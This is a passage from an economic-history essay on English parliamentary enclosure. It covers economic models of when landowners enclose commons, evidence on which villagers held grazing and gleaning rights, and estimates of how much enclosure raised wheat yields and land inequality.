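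Cohen and Weitzman's model fits the older enclosures better than those of 1750 to 1830. They focused mainly on the three centuries before 1750, and thought that many of the later Acts gave legal form to changes that had already happened. They also assume that anyone could move to a village and claim an equal share of its produce. They found no evidence that medieval villagers kept newcomers out, but by the eighteenth century a common right usually belonged to a particular holding or cottage, and the manor court had rules about who could graze what.

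Other economists found exceptions to Weitzman's result. De Meza and Gould (1985), in *Free access vs private ownership*, pointed out that he had proved overcrowding only for land of average quality or better. On poor land the outcome is ambiguous, which matters in England because many enclosure Acts covered only waste. De Meza and Gould (1987) found several cases in which everyone who loses free access ends up better off, even without compensation. In some of these cases, this holds even if the new owners gain monopoly power or can hold down wages as the main employer.

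Congar and Hotte (2014), in *Open Access vs. Restricted Access with Two Variable Factors*, think Weitzman described only the short run, because in his model workers can change industry but capital cannot. In the long run, when owners restrict access to land, both workers and capital move from it to manufacturing. Suppose farming on the open land used £2 of capital for each worker and manufacturing used £1. The workers leaving the land would bring more capital per head than manufacturing had before, so manufacturing workers would become more productive and better paid. If farming used less capital per head than manufacturing, wages would fall. Restricting access can therefore raise or lower wages in the long run, depending on which industry uses more capital per worker.

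Congar and Hotte list other published exceptions, including one that concerns the fallback. Jean-Marie Baland and Patrick Francois argued in 2005 that open access works as a kind of insurance, since people can turn to the common when other income fails. Comparing average earnings would leave out this benefit.

### When fencing costs more than it adds

Weitzman assumed that setting up private property costs nothing, but in practice somebody has to pay for the fences, the survey and the lawyers. De Meza and Gould (1992), in *The Social Efficiency of Private Decisions to Enforce Property Rights*, let each owner decide whether the expense is worth it. They found that even under perfect competition, owners may enforce their rights more or less than is best for the economy as a whole.

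Landowners can enclose too much land because enclosure can raise their rents without raising output. Suppose that enclosing all the land in a country leaves output at 100 but turns 33 of it from villagers' income into rent. Landowners would be willing to spend up to 33 on fences and lawyers to enclose it. If they spend 20, they gain 13, the villagers lose 33, and the country as a whole loses 20.

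De Meza and Gould also found that the same economy can have more than one stable state. Whether land ends up open or private may then depend on where the economy started, or on what owners expect each other to do.

Baker and Conning (2026), in *A Model of Enclosures*, combine both of these results and Weitzman's in a single model. They use it mainly to study when owners will enclose land, and whether owners will enclose more or less than is good for the economy. The model also shows how productive enclosure has to be before workers gain from it.

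### Baker and Conning's threshold

The model has one crop, which people grow with land and labour. On common land, output is *A* × *T*^(1−α) × *L*^α, where *T* is the amount of land, *L* is the number of workers and *A* is the general level of productivity. Adding 1 per cent more workers raises output by about α per cent, where α is between 0 and 1. On enclosed land, the same formula is multiplied by θ, the productivity gain from enclosure. If θ is 1.2, enclosing land raises its output by 20 per cent with the same number of workers.

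Anyone can use the common, and its users keep everything they produce. On enclosed land, owners compete for workers and pay them their marginal product, which under this formula comes to a share α of output, and keep the rest as rent. People move freely between the common and enclosed land until they earn the same in both.

Baker and Conning draw their diagrams with α at two-thirds. The arithmetic is easier to follow with many identical parishes in place of their plots of land. Each parish has 100 villagers who produce 100 in total and keep all of it, so each villager earns 1. If one parish encloses and its owner keeps all 100 people, the last worker adds αθ to output. With θ at 1.2 this is 0.8, less than the wage of 1 that a worker could get by using the common next door, so the owner lets people go until the last remaining worker adds as much as he is paid. If αθ is more than 1, the owner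 hires extra people instead. Employment stays the same when αθ equals 1, which means a θ of 1/α, or 1.5 in this example. Enclosure therefore has to raise productivity by half before an enclosed parish employs as many people as it did when it was open.

The table follows from Baker and Conning's formulas. The rents are per parish, before the cost of enclosing.

| Productivity gain θ | Workers in the first parish to enclose | Rent in the first parish | Rent in the last parish | Output per parish when all have enclosed | Labour's income per parish when all have enclosed |
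|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 | 15 | 33 | 100 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 51 | 26 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 1.45 | 90 | 45 | 48 | 145 | 97 |
| 1.6 | 121 | 61 | 53 | 160 | 107 |

If θ is 1.2, the first owner to enclose keeps 51 of his 100 villagers, who produce about 77. He pays them 51 and has 26 left. The other 49 spread across the commons of the other parishes, where they are too few to make much difference, so everyone still earns about 1. But as more owners enclose, the remaining commons become crowded and each user gets less from them. Owners can then pay less too, because the common is their workers' alternative. When half the parishes have enclosed, people earn about 0.91. When all have, people earn 0.80, a fifth less than before enclosure, even though output is a fifth higher.

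Falling wages benefit anyone who has land to enclose, which is why the rent rises from 26 in the first parish to 40 in the last, although the land is the same everywhere. Suppose it costs 30 to enclose a parish. The first owner would lose money, so he might leave his land open. Once about 43 per cent of parishes have enclosed, wages are low enough to make enclosure profitable. Each further enclosure then makes the next one more profitable, so either all the parishes end up enclosed or none do.

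To decide which of these is more likely, Baker and Conning use a method from game theory in which each owner has a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ and thinks all levels of enclosure by the others are equally likely. He then expects an average rent of about 31.5, slightly more than the cost of 30, so everyone encloses. This leaves the country worse off, because enclosing a parish costs 30 but raises output by only 20. Owners gain 10 and workers lose 20. Baker and Conning call this a tragedy of enclosure, by analogy with the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin shared land by overusing it.

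Above the threshold, the process works in reverse. With θ at 1.6, the first enclosed parish takes on 121 workers, 21 of them from elsewhere. This relieves the pressure on the commons, so wages rise everywhere and rents fall, from 61 in the first parish to 53 in the last. If enclosing costs something between these figures, owners stop part of the way through. They may stop too early. An owner has to pay a new worker 1, which is what the worker got from the common, but output on the common falls by only two-thirds of that when he leaves, because the people who stay have more room. The other third is a gain to the country that the owner doesn't receive.

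Under full enclosure, workers can miss out on most or all of the growth. When θ is 1.45, output rises by 45 per cent but workers end up 3 per cent poorer. When θ is 1.6, output rises by 60 per cent and workers' incomes by only 7 per cent. In both cases their share of output falls from 100 per cent to two-thirds. The productivity gain workers need to break even depends heavily on α, which Baker and Conning chose for illustration and did not estimate from English farms. If α were 0.5, productivity would have to double, and if it were 0.8, a 25 per cent gain would be enough. Historians disagree about how large θ was in real parishes, which depends on yields and costs.

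In the model, people move freely between parishes, so they always earn the same in enclosed and open ones. This makes the model harder to test, because a historian who compared the two kinds of parish would find no difference in earnings even if enclosure were lowering earnings in both.

### Commons with rules, and compensation

In these examples the common is open to everyone and nobody receives compensation. Neither was generally true in England, and Baker and Conning add two more numbers to allow for this.

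The first, μ, measures how well a community regulates its common. When μ is 0, people keep their share of the common only by using it, so some stay on crowded land just to keep their claim. When μ is 1, the community recognises their rights even if they work elsewhere. Charging users a fee equal to the full value of the land would have the same effect. Either way, people have no reason to crowd onto the common, and labour goes where it produces most.

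Some modern evidence suggests that security of this kind affects where people live. In the 1990s Mexico gave certificates of ownership to households that had previously had to keep using their land or lose it. Baker and Conning cite a study by Alain de Janvry and colleagues, which found that households with a certificate were 28 per cent more likely to have a member who had migrated. They describe this as consistent with labour displacement. But these families had gained a firmer right to their land, so the finding is better evidence that people will leave when they can keep their claim than of what happens to people whom an owner has shut out.

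The threshold falls as μ rises. It equals 1/α − μ(1−α)/α, or 1.5 − 0.5μ when α is two-thirds. On a perfectly regulated common (μ = 1), the threshold is therefore 1, and any productivity gain will lead an enclosed parish to take on more workers. This is partly a real effect, because the community has already kept surplus people off the land, leaving the encloser none to remove.

For workers' incomes, though, the lower threshold partly reflects who is assumed to receive the income from land rights. On a perfectly regulated common, a parish produces 100, of which 67 is the return to labour and 33 the return to land rights. After full enclosure with θ at 1.2, labour receives 80. Workers' income therefore rises from 67 to 80 if a local chief or landlord had been collecting the 33, but falls from 100 to 80 if the villagers had been receiving it themselves. Baker and Conning work out both cases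 and find that better regulation lowers the threshold at which workers gain only if somebody else keeps the land income. If the households receive it, the threshold stays at 1.5 however good the regulation is.

If enclosure slightly raised wages in an English village, a labourer with no access to the common might gain, while a cottager earning the same wage might lose grazing and fuel worth more than the raise. Counting only wages would make enclosure look good for both of them.

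The second number, τ, is the share of the land's old rental value that an encloser must give its former users. The law may require him to pay it, or the users may be strong enough to make him. Baker and Conning draw on earlier work on the American frontier, which describes land as changing hands by "raid" or by "trade". In their model, enclosure is a raid when τ is 0 and a trade when τ is 1.

Regulating a common well can make matters worse if right-holders are not compensated when it is enclosed. In the earlier case, where θ is 1.2 and enclosing a parish costs 30, the first owner to enclose an unregulated common would get a rent of only 26, so he might not enclose. If the common were perfectly regulated, he would get about 58, because workers would no longer expect to be paid for giving up their place on it. Even the last owner would get 40, so every owner would enclose and the country would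 lose 10 per parish, as before. If the first owner had to compensate the right-holders in full, he would owe them 33 on top of the 30 for enclosing. The total of 63 is more than the 58 he would gain, so he would leave the common alone.

Compensation without regulation causes the opposite problem, since it can stop enclosures that would have been worth their cost. Owners enclose the amount of land that is best for the economy only when μ and τ are both 1. This condition does not determine who should receive the gains. In England τ was above 0, because owners of recognised rights received land in exchange, but it varied widely among villagers.

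### Wages, employers and Parliament in the models

Workers lose a common in both the bargaining example and Baker and Conning's model, but the harm is different. In Baker and Conning's model, a dismissed worker can immediately earn the same wage on another farm, so he loses nothing by being dismissed, either before or after enclosure. Enclosure may make him poorer, but it never makes him dependent on any one employer, and his wage starts to fall as soon as enclosure spreads. Their model therefore does not support the claim that power falls before wages, which requires jobs to be hard to replace, as they are in the bargaining example. It does add a reason why *d* might fall for everyone at once, including people whose own common is still open.

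The figures of 80, 97 and 107 depend on employers competing for workers, because labour receives two-thirds of output on enclosed land only if they do. If all the farmers in a district agreed to pay 10 per cent less, labour would receive 60 per cent. With θ at 1.6, workers would then earn 96 instead of 107, which is less than the original 100. The threshold would rise from 1.5 to about 1.67.

Farmers cannot easily maintain such an agreement while the common is open, because workers would go back to the common. Once the last common has gone, farmers can pay less without losing their workers. So even if wages were always competitive before full enclosure, that would be weak evidence that they stayed competitive afterwards. Baker and Conning deliberately leave out collusion. Their results on overcrowding and wasteful enclosure need only the weaker assumption that owners ignore the losses of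 the people they displace. Even with collusion, workers would not necessarily lose, since de Meza and Gould found cases in which workers gain despite a powerful employer.

Baker and Conning consider one kind of concentrated power, a single company that controls all the land that could be enclosed. They have in mind Edward Gibbon Wakefield, a nineteenth-century promoter of British colonies, who noticed that settlers would not work for wages when they could easily get land of their own. He wanted governments to charge enough for land to keep settlers working for wages longer. In the model, a single company always avoids the deadlock in which each owner waits for the others to enclose. With θ at 1.2 and a cost of 30, the company knows that enclosing everything will bring in 40 per parish, so it encloses everything.

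With θ at 1.6, suppose enclosing a parish costs 50. Separate owners would enclose every parish, since even the last brings in 53. The same company would stop at about three-quarters, because further enclosure would raise wages and reduce the rent on all the land it had already enclosed. So an owner with enough power keeps wages down in both cases. It takes away the common when enclosed land needs few workers, and leaves some of it open when enclosed land needs many. English landowners were closer to the separate owners because they acted parish by parish, although sitting in the same Parliament may have helped them coordinate.

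None of these models includes politics. Baker and Conning show what happens if τ falls, but they take both τ and the cost of enclosing as given. In England, landowners had a large say in both through the Acts, which decided whose claims counted and who paid for the fences. If enclosure also made landowners richer and their opponents poorer, it could have lowered τ for the next parish, adding a second feedback to the one through wages. The conclusion that owners who do not have to pay compensation will sometimes enclose land wastefully still holds, but the models can't be used to explain why compensation was low or to determine whether people who lost land also lost political voice.

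The models also treat all workers as alike. Everyone on Weitzman's common takes an equal share of the produce, and everyone in Baker and Conning's villages starts with an income of 1. In a real village, one family might have grazed two cows by legal right, while another gathered fuel because nobody stopped them and a third had no use of the common. When the common closed, *d* fell a long way for the first family, though they might have received a plot of land in return. It may hardly have changed for the third, except through changes in their neighbours' wages.

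## What commoners owned and lost

Whether a labouring family lost its independence through enclosure depends on what it had been getting from the common, if it had used the common at all. Historians disagree about what families got from the common, and disagree even more about how many used it.

### The value of a cow, and of everything else

Besides grazing and fuel, a common gave villagers somewhere to fatten geese, and women and children gathered nuts, berries and mushrooms there. After the harvest they gleaned, picking up the ears of corn that the reapers had left. The corn came from other people's crops, but villagers thought of gleaning as the same kind of customary claim as their use of the common.

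Of all these uses, keeping a cow was probably worth the most. Some eighteenth-century writers put its value at up to half a labourer's yearly wage. Tan (2002), in *‘The Bull Is Half the Herd’*, reworked nine estimates from the 1790s and early 1800s. In these estimates, a cow brought in about £9.30 a year on average. The grazing right cost roughly £0.25 and the winter hay £3.50, which left a profit of £5.55. But a cow gives no milk until she has calved, and the £9.30 figure is based on every cow calving every year. Tan thinks that about two in three did. At that rate, the average profit falls to £2.48, or 14 per cent of a man's annual income.

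The two-in-three figure is a rule of thumb based on scattered records. On two specialist cheese farms in Cheshire, 80 to 90 per cent of cows calved. If 85 per cent had calved, the average cow would have been worth about £4.15. Location mattered even more, with Tan's revised values ranging from £0.94 at Welton to £5.86 in Buckinghamshire.

A cow could not support a family at any of these values, but it could help a family through some weeks without work or let a man hold out a little longer for better terms. Many labourers could not afford a cow, which cost about £10, more than half a year's wages.

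Some employers of labourers, and some who wrote for them, thought that commons affected how men worked. *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women* (Humphries 1990) quotes Joseph Plymley, who surveyed farming in Shropshire and complained that a common gave labourers "a sort of independence", so that they missed many days' work. Robert Barclay wanted farmers to sell hay to their labourers, because a man who relied on his employer for hay would "keep more closely by his work". Writers like Plymley may have exaggerated how idle commoners were, but they regarded a labourer's ability to turn down work as real and as a nuisance.

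Humphries argues that women and children were the main users of the commons, which helps to explain why a cow was worth keeping. Tan's £2.48 is before any deduction for labour. If the £10 tied up in the cow could have earned 5 per cent elsewhere, only about £2 is left to pay for a year of milking and herding. A man earning 7s a week would not have given up his job for that, but his wife and children often had few other ways to earn. Much of the farm work open to women was seasonal, and a mother could not easily leave a baby she was breastfeeding. Humphries cites figures from the historian Keith Snell that put average female earnings in four south-eastern counties at £5.20 a year in 1801–5, so the £2.48 from an average cow was nearly half what a woman earned in a year.

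Humphries valued the other uses at market prices where people traded common rights or their products, and at the prices of similar goods where they did not. No single kind of gathering would have kept a woman busy all year, but she could combine several with housework and childcare. One account Humphries cites suggests that a hard-working family could glean enough corn for its bread through the winter. Another observer noted that the amount gleaned hardly varied between good and bad harvests, so gleaning helped most when bread was expensive.

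Humphries concludes that losing the commons made families dependent on wages and changed women's economic position within the family. A man's wage could stay the same while his wife lost most of what she had contributed. Historians often measure living standards by the real wages of adult men, which would show no change.

### Who had a right to graze

The most detailed evidence on labourers comes from Leigh Shaw-Taylor's *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001), a study of ten settlements in the south and east Midlands. People there generally acquired pasture rights by holding land in the open fields or by occupying a cottage that carried a right. Shaw-Taylor therefore identified the owners of such land and cottages, then their tenants, and then everyone's occupation, as he explains in *Who had access to common land?* (2025).

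At Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire in 1798, 53 dwellings carried common rights, each for two cows, a bullock and six sheep. Labourers made up 64 per cent of the village's men, but they owned only 2 or 3 per cent of these dwellings and rented between seven and ten of them (13 to 18 per cent). Farmers rented 69 per cent, and some held as many as five. Only one labourer had any land, a quarter of an acre that came with no grazing rights. Other villages gave similar results, and Shaw-Taylor concludes that 85 per cent of agricultural labourers had no access to common land by the end of the century. Craftsmen and traders did somewhat better, but most had no common-right cottage either.

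J. M. Neeson had described Northamptonshire very differently in *Commoners* (1993). She argued that people lived partly from the commons even in ordinary hill and vale villages, which had much less waste than the forests and fens. Her thesis, *Common right and enclosure in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire*, explains that everyone who occupied land in the open fields had a right of pasture, however small the holding. In forest and fen parishes, and in others with a large waste, people with no land collected wood and furze.

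The two historians disagree partly about whom to count. Neeson is reluctant to call commoners peasants, but does so because the word draws attention to the land and rights they held. She includes small farmers and village craftsmen among them. A wheelwright with three acres in the open fields is therefore a commoner, but would be left out of a count of labourers. Both historians could be right about the same village.

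Burton Latimer, which Parliament enclosed in 1803, is harder to reconcile with Shaw-Taylor's findings. It had a wold, or rough pasture, of about 800 acres. According to the local history site burtonlatimer.info, which adapts Neeson's account, people could use the wold simply because they lived in the parish. Thomas Daniels told the enclosure commissioners that he had kept one, two or three cows there as he pleased, and that every "house dweller" who could get a cow did the same. House dwellers could also pay 4s, and later 2s, to put the cow on the stubble after harvest, which cottagers with a formal right did for free.

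Seventy-eight people, almost half the parish, signed a petition against the Bill. About two-thirds of them apparently neither owned nor rented land. Lists of men liable for the militia give the occupations of 23 of these landless petitioners, including six labourers, five weavers, four servants and four craftsmen.

A search for common rights at Burton Latimer that traced only land and cottages would miss most of these people. Shaw-Taylor's method works well where rights came only with property, as they apparently did at Weston Turville, but it cannot detect use based on residence or custom. Witness evidence can overstate common rights, because villagers facing enclosure had good reason to claim as much as they could. At Burton Latimer, though, the tithe owner also supported the poor inhabitants' claim to graze cows and cut furze on the wold.

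Large wastes open to everyone may have been rare. Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, used charity-owned land as a sample of the whole country. They estimate that 27 per cent of land was common in 1600, and that most of it was stinted, meaning that rules limited the number of animals and kept out people without a formal right. They estimate that waste the landless could use made up only 4 per cent of land, and most of it was poor.

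The Foundation for Common Land's *Origins of Common Land* gives a higher figure, with manorial waste subject to common rights covering about 10 per cent of land in the mid-eighteenth century. The two estimates measure slightly different things, because the poor could not necessarily use every waste. Charity land may also under-represent moors and mountains, if donors tended to give land that brought in a useful rent. But even at 10 per cent, many villages would have had nothing like Burton Latimer's wold. And 4 per cent of the country could still matter to many families, since a small patch of poor land might supply fuel to a whole village.

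### Gleaning and the limits of custom

An old custom that nearly everyone followed, such as gleaning, did not necessarily give anyone a right that a court would enforce. In 1787 Mary Houghton gleaned on James Steel's farm in Timworth, Suffolk, and Steel sued for trespass. The Court of Common Pleas ruled in *Steel against Houghton et Uxor* (1788) that nobody had a common-law right to glean, even if they were poor and legally settled in the parish.

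Lord Loughborough, who gave the leading judgment, argued that some places had no custom of gleaning and that nobody could say exactly who was entitled to glean. Judges had objected to the rights of "inhabitants" in Gateward's case for much the same reason. Loughborough also thought that the law should not turn a farmer's charity into a duty, and that a right to glean would encourage "the insolence of the poor". Gleaning was therefore a privilege that a farmer could withdraw.

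The ruling did not end gleaning. *Gleaners, farmers and the failure of legal sanctions in England 1750–1850* (King, 2009) describes attempts to use the courts against gleaners as a failure. Farmers may have had a practical reason to leave the custom alone. At Timworth, Steel was one of four farmers who together paid 95 per cent of the local tax for poor relief, according to *The Rise of Property and the Death of the Moral Economy* (Martel, 2023). If gleaners went hungry, these farmers would have had to pay for much of their relief.

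Other kinds of access also outlasted the law that had supported them. *Enclosure stories* (McDonagh and Daniels, 2012) found that Northamptonshire parishes kept paying villagers for killing sparrows, moles and hedgehogs long after enclosure. This suggests that village children, who earned some of these payments, could still go into the new fields.

A family might therefore have brought home as much corn after 1788 as before. But it now needed permission from a farmer who might also be the husband's employer, and a fallback that an employer can take away is little use in a dispute with him. Neeson's thesis describes a similar change in Northamptonshire after enclosure, when the landless came to rely less on rights and more on privileges and benevolence.

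### Who received land, and why many sold it

At enclosure, the commissioners gave land to the owners of open-field strips and common rights. If a labourer rented a cottage that carried a right to graze two cows, his landlord received the land and the labourer received nothing. At Weston Turville, nearly every labourer who had a common right would have been in this position. People who used the common by custom had no individual claim either, though commissioners sometimes set aside a plot for the poor as a group.

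At Burton Latimer, the commissioners replaced the 800 acres of wold with about 73 acres of unimproved land. The rector and churchwardens were to let this land and spend the rent on poor relief as they saw fit. A family that had kept a cow without needing relief could get only money from this land, and only if it became poor enough to ask for help. Humphries cites evidence from Warwickshire that commissioners there became less generous to the poor over time.

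Owners of cottage rights did get land, but Tan reports that most received two or three acres at best, and more often less than one. She assumes a cow needed three acres of enclosed land, so most of these plots were too small. Owners with enough grass still needed a bull. Before enclosure, a large landowner usually had to provide one for everybody's cows, but afterwards cottagers had to hire one and had fewer chances of a successful mating. Tan estimates that this cut the value of an average cow from £2.48 to £1.17. It may explain why Arthur Young met cottagers at Baldon in Oxfordshire who still had two to four acres each but had stopped keeping cows.

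Fencing cost small owners more per acre. A square plot of 200 acres has a hundred times the area of a square two-acre plot but only ten times the boundary, about 3,935 yards compared with 394. Neighbours could share a hedge, but this did not remove the disadvantage.

Suppose an owner received two acres in exchange for a right to graze two cows. The plot would bring in roughly £2.50 a year at Tan's figure of about 25s an acre for enclosed pasture. If enclosing it cost £12 an acre, Turner's high figure, the owner would owe £24. Interest at 5 per cent would be £1.20 a year, leaving the owner £1.30.

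A landlord who had been letting the two grazing rights for 5s each would still be better off with the two acres, getting £1.30 a year instead of 50p (10s). A cottager who owned the rights and used them to keep two cows would have given up about £4.96 a year, a serious loss. He could sell the cows for perhaps £20, which would nearly pay for the enclosure, but he would then have spent his savings on fences.

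Small farmers who already had land gained from higher rents on it but lost their grazing. Tan calculates that such a farmer needed about 6.4 acres for the rise in rent to make up for each cow he gave up. Using changes in farm profits instead, she gets about 5 acres in districts with heavy arable soil and 25 where the soil was light. In the pasture districts for which she had figures, profits did not rise, so no amount of land would have been enough. These calculations assume that whoever tended the cow could not spend that time on other paid work, which is more realistic for a wife or child than for a man.

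With debts to pay and too little land for a cow, many owners sold. Neeson traced them through land-tax records. In many enclosed parishes in Northamptonshire, two-thirds of commoners sold some or all of their land or gave up rented holdings. In neighbouring parishes that still had open fields, the share was half that over the same period. If the parishes were otherwise alike, about a third of commoners would have sold or given up land even without enclosure, and enclosure accounts for roughly another third.

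Burton Latimer fits this pattern. Five years after the enclosure award, seven of its 22 owner-occupiers had no land left, six had less than before, and nine had kept or increased their holdings. Nearly half of the 24 tenants no longer rented any land. Charities sold land too, because about half of their boards of trustees needed money to pay for enclosure.

A sale did not always mean ruin, because the seller got the price of the land and could choose when to leave farming. McDonagh and Daniels quote Neeson's estimate that 49 per cent of Northamptonshire landholders were dispossessed, but some of them would probably have sold without an enclosure. But counting farms can hide real losses. Humphries cites Turner's finding that in several Buckinghamshire villages, tradesmen, professionals and small investors from the towns replaced many independent smallholders, even though the number of holdings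 of each size hardly changed.

### How many people the warning fits

McDonagh and Daniels report that about two-thirds of Northamptonshire parishes had an enclosure Act in the century after 1730. If 15 per cent of labourers in those parishes had pasture rights, as in Shaw-Taylor's villages, about 10 per cent of the county's labouring families lost grazing through the Acts. If every parish had been like Burton Latimer, the Acts would have closed commons that up to two-thirds of families were entitled to use. The lower figure is more plausible for cow grazing in ordinary arable villages, because most labourers had no cottage right and Clark and Clark found little waste open to the landless. More families would have lost fuel than grazing.

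In parishes with a large waste, such as those in forest and fen, most households could suffer losses. This may also be true of parts of the north. Humphries cites work by June Sheppard showing that every established household in the Yorkshire townships she surveyed could use the waste. But much of the northern upland is still common. *Commons in the British Landscape* puts over 70 per cent of England's remaining common land in Cumbria, North Yorkshire, Devon and County Durham. In the south-east, the south-west and along the Welsh border, the Acts enclosed so little land that few people can have lost rights through them, though people may have lost rights in earlier enclosures.

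In a Midland village, small owners and tenants who worked their own land had the most to lose, as did the minority of labourers and craftsmen who kept a cow. They had something like the independence the warning describes, though most of them still needed wages or a trade. The 85 per cent of labourers who kept no cow could still lose fuel and, as in Weitzman's model, wages, so Shaw-Taylor goes too far when he writes that people without common rights lost nothing at enclosure.

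## Whether farming technique or landlords' political power drove enclosure

Comparisons between enclosure and AI usually assume that a new technology makes ordinary people less necessary. Enclosure was a change in property law, so the comparison holds only if better farming methods lay behind it. Eighteenth-century farmers were replacing the fallow year, in which a field lay bare to recover, with turnips and clover, which fed animals and restored the soil. Unlike the threshing machines that came later, these crops did not replace workers. If the crops needed enclosed fields, Parliament was helping farmers adopt a better technique, but landowners must have had other reasons for enclosing if open-field farmers could grow them almost as well.

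Karl Marx thought that technique and power were both at work. *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions* (Allen, 2016) explains Marx's theory that a society's techniques can come into conflict with its property rules, and reviews how he applied it to English farming. Marx also called the enclosure Acts robbery. The two ideas are compatible, since a technique can create a gain while the law determines who receives it.

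Landowners enclosed because they expected higher rents, and they generally got them. Rent can rise because the land produces more, or because the landlord takes more of what it already produces. Economic historians disagree mainly about how much of the increase came from each.

### Open-field farming in the 1760s

Arthur Young believed that enclosure made land more productive, and described the open-field farmer as "a mere horse in a team". In 1808 he compared two Cambridgeshire parishes separated only by a hedge. Farmers harvested 24 bushels of wheat an acre in enclosed Childersley and 16 in the open fields of Hardwicke, according to Heldring and colleagues. The 50 per cent difference comes from only one pair of parishes, and Young was a committed campaigner for enclosure.

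Figures that Young had collected forty years earlier give a different impression. Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, used Young's notes on 231 farms, of which 159 were enclosed, 27 open and 45 partly open. For each farm, Allen calculated the revenue left after subtracting all costs except land, with the farmer's own labour counted as a cost at a labourer's wage. He then compared this surplus with what the farmer paid in rent, tithes and taxes.

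| Pounds per acre | Open farms | Partly open farms | Enclosed farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 2.16 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Rent | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Tithes and taxes | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Left to the farmer | 1.22 | 0.88 | 0.24 |

Rent and taxes took most of the surplus on enclosed farms but less than half on open farms, so a landlord who could renegotiate every lease might roughly double his rents without anyone farming better.

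The table makes open farms look more productive than they were. It divides each farm's surplus by its own acres and leaves out the common where its animals also grazed. The open farms were also on warmer, drier land. After correcting for both, Allen found no clear difference in efficiency between open and enclosed farms. His margin of error suggests that an efficiency gain of more than about 6 per cent was unlikely, provided his corrections were right.

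The farmers' choice of crops supports this. Turnips and clover covered 13 per cent of the ploughed land on open farms and 23 per cent on enclosed ones. Farmers on open farms were slower to adopt these crops, but they had already cut their fallow to 21 per cent, compared with a third under the traditional three-year rotation. They harvested 24.5 bushels of wheat per acre, slightly more than the 22.5 bushels on enclosed farms.

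Allen also found that farmers valued the right to graze a sheep on the common at about 6 shillings a year, close to what Young's figures imply a sheep earned there. If overgrazing had made the commons worthless, as some economic theories predict, nobody would have paid for that right. These commons were therefore better run than the unregulated ones in Weitzman's model.

Allen suggests two reasons why landlords accepted such low rents. Some tenants held long leases at customary rates, and farmers controlled the choice of crops, so they would not have agreed to modernise unless they kept some of the benefit. Nearly every Act cancelled existing leases, and enclosure ended the village's control over cropping. On this account, enclosure took bargaining power from tenant farmers. The average open farm in the sample had 247 acres, so these tenants were not poor cottagers.

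Young did not record how these tenants held their land, so Allen could not test this explanation. Enclosed farms also paid no more rent per acre than open ones, which is another difficulty for Allen. He can explain this by the better land and larger commons of the open farms, but then his conclusion depends heavily on his corrections. The sample also has no farms on the heaviest clay, where turnips did badly and enclosure might have helped more. In his 1992 book on the south Midlands, Allen found that wheat yields were on average only 1.9 per cent higher in enclosed parishes than in open ones, but nearly 14 per cent higher in the heavy arable district.

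### Comparing parishes with and without an Act

Heldring and colleagues have much more data, from surveys that officials made around 1836 to replace the tithe with a money payment. Their main comparison covers wheat yields in 3,641 rural parishes, of which 1,163 had an enclosure Act between 1750 and 1830. Parishes with an Act typically produced just under 22 bushels an acre, compared with just under 21 in parishes without one. After adjusting for soil, altitude and location, the difference is about 3 per cent.

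The 3 per cent from this simple comparison probably understates the effect of enclosure, because many parishes without an Act were already partly or fully enclosed. Their owners had enclosed land by agreement or piece by piece, had presumably gained from doing so, and had less reason to pay for an Act.

To get round this, Heldring and colleagues used what economists call an instrument, something that affected a parish's chance of getting an Act but had no other connection with its farming. Their instrument relies on differences in strictness between the committees of mostly local MPs that checked each Bill against the standing orders. Because of these differences, similar parishes in different places had different chances of success.

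The records rarely list a committee's full membership, and a parish that never petitioned never had a committee. Heldring and colleagues therefore calculated the share of petitions that succeeded among the 350 parishes nearest to each parish, excluding the parish itself. For Meldreth in Cambridgeshire, this area extends into Hertfordshire and Bedfordshire. Meldreth's committee in 1813 included an MP for Hertfordshire and at least one from Cambridgeshire.

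Going from an area where every petition failed to one where every petition passed would raise a parish's chance of having an Act by 58 percentage points and the natural logarithm of its wheat yield by 0.26. If the pass rate affects yields only by making an Act more likely, an Act raises that logarithm by 0.26 divided by 0.58, or 0.45. Heldring and colleagues report this as a 45 per cent increase in yield, though a rise of 0.45 in a natural logarithm is strictly 57 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 to 127 per cent.

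The same method shows a large increase in land inequality. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone owns land of equal value and 1 when one person owns it all. It averaged 0.74 across the parishes, and an Act raised it by 0.22. This measure covers everyone who owned or rented a plot, with tenants who owned no land counted as holding zero value. It leaves out labourers with no plot, so it mainly shows larger landowners gaining relative to smaller ones.

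### How far to trust the 45 per cent

The result depends on pass rates having no other connection with farming. That would be false if, say, prosperous districts both farmed better and hired better lawyers. Heldring and colleagues checked seven earlier characteristics, including tax payments in 1525, suitability for wheat and the number of MPs living in the parish, and found no clear relation to the pass rate. They also recalculated the pass rate without each parish's closest neighbours. Leaving out up to about 100 of the 350 made little difference, but beyond that the effect on yields declined to zero. This may be because more distant parishes had different MPs, or because the result partly reflects something else that nearby parishes shared.

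The surveys also covered the Midlands poorly, because many enclosures there had already given tithe owners land in place of the tithe. Where an Act had replaced only part of the tithe, surveyors often recorded yields only on land that the Act had not enclosed. Removing the affected counties or parishes from the analysis hardly changed the result, which is reassuring, but the yields on the unrecorded land are still unknown.

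Even if the method is sound, the 45 per cent gain applies only to some parishes, because an instrument can measure the effect only in places whose decision depended on it. Here, those are the parishes that would have sought and obtained an Act if their chances were good, but not if their chances were poor. Parishes that had already enclosed most of their land had the least to gain and would not have sought an Act in either case. Heldring and colleagues estimate that yields after an Act would have been much the same everywhere, so the gain depended on how well a parish would have done without one. Piecemeal enclosure had already brought some parishes close to the yields that others reached only by an Act.

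In their introduction, they say the average effect is 75 to 78 per cent smaller than the headline figure, which puts the average gain in yields at about 11 per cent. In their appendix, they instead say that selection explains 75 per cent of the gap between the simple comparison and the headline figure for yields, and 78 per cent for inequality. That would make the average gain in yields about 14 per cent. For inequality, the two readings give an average rise in the Gini coefficient of roughly 0.05 or 0.08. These averages rely partly on extrapolation, because few parishes that seemed very unlikely to seek an Act had one.

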